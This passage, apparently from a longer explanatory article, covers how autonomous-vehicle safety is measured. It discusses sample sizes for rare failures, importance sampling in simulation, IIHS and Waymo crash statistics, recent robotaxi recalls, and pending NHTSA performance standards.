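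The size of the improvement is also very uncertain. By the rule of three, the final network's rate could still be as high as 0.6 collisions per 100 miles, only a quarter below the previous network's measured 0.83. The previous network's four collisions are themselves compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.1. The fine-tuning may well have helped, but 480 miles with parked cars as the only obstacles isn't enough to show that it eliminated collisions. A longer simulation would have been easy to run, and 5,000 miles without a collision would have lowered the upper bound to 0.06.

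### How many encounters a rare class needs

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of encounters with debris, engineers need 299 encounters without a failure. A system that fails in 0.5% of encounters, half the limit, passes this test only 22% of the time. Allowing one or two failures would let good systems pass more often, but the test would need more encounters, and engineers must choose how many failures to allow before they start.

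| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

If the class makes up 0.03% of 20-second segments, a fleet records 299 examples in about a million segments, or 5,500 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars drives that long in less than an hour and a half, although someone still has to find the examples. If a car meets a fallen motorcycle rider once every 100,000 hours, 299 encounters take about 30 million hours, or about two years for 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day. The software would change many times in that period, and each failure could kill someone, so engineers have to rely on simulation and test tracks for such a class.

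Deaths are too rare for most fleets to measure their death rate directly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They used the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human rate. If its rate is similar to the human rate, it would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, but some of those miles were driven with older software, whose record may not apply to the current version.

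### Making rare failures common in simulation

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a collision rate. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is abrupt, and the car hits the other vehicle in 10% of abrupt cut-ins and in no others. The true collision rate is then 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. If the simulator produces abrupt cut-ins as rarely as real traffic does, engineers need about a million runs to see 100 collisions, which gives an estimate with a standard error of about 10% of the rate.

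With importance sampling, the simulator produces abrupt cut-ins more often, and a weight corrects for this afterwards. Each run x has the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of its traffic on real roads and q(x) is the probability in the simulator. The estimated collision rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that end in a collision, divided by the number of all runs. If half of the simulated cut-ins are abrupt, each abrupt one has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 cut-ins are abrupt and 100 of those end in a collision, so the estimate is 100 · 0.002/2,000 = 0.0001. The standard error is again about 10%, with one five-hundredth of the runs.

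The saving depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the car also hits the other vehicle in one of every 10,000 gentle cut-ins, which doubles the true collision rate. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 simulated gentle cut-ins include no such collision, in which case the estimate stays at about half the true rate. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate elevenfold.

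### Learning where to look

Accelerated testing methods learn during the simulation which traffic to produce more often. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats everything around the tested system as an adversary that chooses an action at each step. The program continually estimates v(s), the probability of failure from each state s. It then multiplies each action's probability by v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the state the action leads to. If the current state has a 1% chance of ending in failure and an action by another driver raises that chance to 5%, the action becomes five times as likely, and its weight is one-fifth.

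With perfect estimates, every run would end in failure and have a total weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give that probability exactly. The estimates are poor at first and improve as more runs end in failure.

The team tested the method on a small grid, where a trained agent had to reach a goal without getting stuck or entering moving lava. The agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes. Ordinary simulation needed an average of 19,306 episodes before its estimate settled, and the new method needed 552. Because the new method's episodes were longer, it reduced the number of simulated time steps only about ninefold, compared with 35-fold for episodes. The team reports that a version for larger problems also needed orders of magnitude fewer samples in simulated driving. But a failure rate of 0.4% is very high for a car, and at lower rates the method has to find its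 first failures before it can learn from them.

### When the traffic model is wrong

Calculating the weights requires the real probability p(x), which comes from a model of traffic. Xu, Huang and colleagues assume that this model is known. If three cut-ins in 1,000 are abrupt on the real road but only one in 1,000 is in the model, every weight on an abrupt cut-in is a third of what it should be, and the estimated collision rate is too low by a factor of three.

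The simulated drivers can also react unrealistically. If they brake to make room more readily than real drivers do, the car may hit them in 2% of abrupt cut-ins instead of 10%. With both mistakes, the estimate is 1 in 50,000, while the true rate is 3 in 10,000, fifteen times as high. More runs would shrink the standard error but not this gap.

Engineers can check for the first mistake by counting abrupt cut-ins in fleet recordings. They can also report the failure rate for abrupt cut-ins separately, since it doesn't depend on how often they happen. The second mistake, about how people react to the car's own actions, is harder to find because recordings contain few reactions to the actions a new version would take.

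### What the crash averages show

Data from real traffic doesn't have these modelling errors, but crashes are rare and companies report them differently from how the public does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, addressed the difference in reporting by sorting the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, then kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on.

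Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate was 81% lower for crashes with injuries and 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes. By city, its overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

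With 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. How the researchers sorted crashes adds further uncertainty. If they had counted 50% more crashes, the reduction would have been 52%. The estimate may also be too low, because many people don't report crashes even when the law requires it, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. A large overall advantage still seems well supported for the software and roads of those years.

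IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

Waymo also compares its injury crashes with the number expected from human drivers. The table gives counts from the company's safety page as of March 2026.

| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
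|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 102 | 57 | −44% |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 | −92% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | −96% |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 | −85% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 44 | 10 | −78% |
| Secondary crash | 35 | 11 | −69% |
| Motorcycle | 31 | 6 | −81% |
| Other | 13 | 3 | −78% |

Waymo's cars had 111 crashes in total against an expected 645, a reduction of 83%. Front-to-rear crashes make up 16% of the expected crashes but 51% of the actual ones. The counts don't show which vehicle hit the other from behind. If other drivers mostly hit Waymo's cars, needless braking may have caused some of these crashes, and they would be a large part of the remaining harm in ordinary driving.

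### What the crash averages hide

A good average can hide a type of situation in which the car fails every time, as with the fallen rider. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and always drives past it illegally, but hits someone in only one of every 1,000 violations. In 50 million miles it would commit 5,000 violations and cause five crashes. Adding those five to the 64 in the IIHS study would change the reduction from 68% to about 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

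Recalls provide evidence about such failures. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where its cars may drive. Companies report the defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, often describing the events in detail.

Detection scores aren't enough, because a car can detect a hazard and still respond badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This would have counted as a success in a detector test. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. In the expected-harm formula, this lowers how often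 the cars meet floods, but not the probability that they fail when they meet one.

A different company's software failed at an earlier stage in smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one of them encountered heavy smoke at an active fire scene in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to the smoke at all.

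In another failure, in May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once they had cleared the junction ahead, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese article about the recall, the software stopped following a signal once the person giving it was out of view. A test that checks single frames would miss this failure because the car's first response was right.

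Not every crash is a model failure. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The crash counts as a model failure if a careful driver would have gone more slowly with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

### Remedies that may not have worked

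Waymo's two repeated problems show how hard it is to verify a fix. In December 2025 the company recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the US accident investigator NTSB, and Waymo had finished installing the update in November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update because most of the incidents had happened after it was installed (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

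This shows that the update didn't eliminate the failure, but the failure rate may still have fallen. If a fleet had 20 violations in the three months before an update and 30 in the twelve months after it, most of the violations would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell by 62%. A proper test should compare conditional failure rates, which requires also counting the school buses that the cars handled correctly.

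The second problem is that Waymo's cars entered closed motorway construction zones, six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All 3,871 affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

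Waymo's cars entered closed motorway lanes eleven more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Tiền Phong. Three of these entries were on 9 November, three days after the company restricted where the cars could drive. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that none of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. California nevertheless banned Waymo's cars from its motorways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped using motorways throughout the US. Its new recalls, for closed lanes and for police hand signals, cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

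The spring report lists thirteen entries in 38 days, and the autumn count is eleven in 40 days. These counts are no evidence that the June update helped, but they don't prove that it failed. The cars may have driven many more motorway miles in autumn, and the spring list may be incomplete. The entries are also not independent. Five of the thirteen spring entries happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, probably because many cars with the same software encountered the same roadworks.

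An acceptance test for this class would need to count how many closures the cars handle correctly, out of hundreds that differ in cones, signs, lighting and road layout. It would also need a comparison with people, who sometimes drive into floods and closed lanes too. The flood and construction reports don't give the number of successful encounters or how often human drivers make the same mistakes, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers.

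### Performance standards in the United States

No US federal standard yet sets a limit on failures by scenario class. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. He wants the rules final before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month he also told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers, Reuters reported.

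Progress on the standard has been slow. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned federal rules set October 2026 as the date for a first notice asking for public comment. A Department of Transportation strategy of 3 September still described the notice as in development, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. On 19 November, Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) listed a proposal on lights for automated vehicles and a workshop on 1 and 2 December, but not the notice.

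The agenda entry calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", along with measures that predict and track safety for each competency. Tracking would help with the school-bus problem, especially if companies also had to report how many encounters their cars handled correctly. Repeatable tests are harder to design for the tail. If NHTSA published a fixed course with one flooded road and one set of cones, companies could train on it, and passing would be weak evidence of how their cars handle other floods and closures. The agency could instead publish the rules for generating scenarios and draw new ones for each test. If a car passed 299 independently drawn scenarios without a failure, that would show a failure rate below 1% for the scenarios those rules can produce, but not for hazards they leave out.
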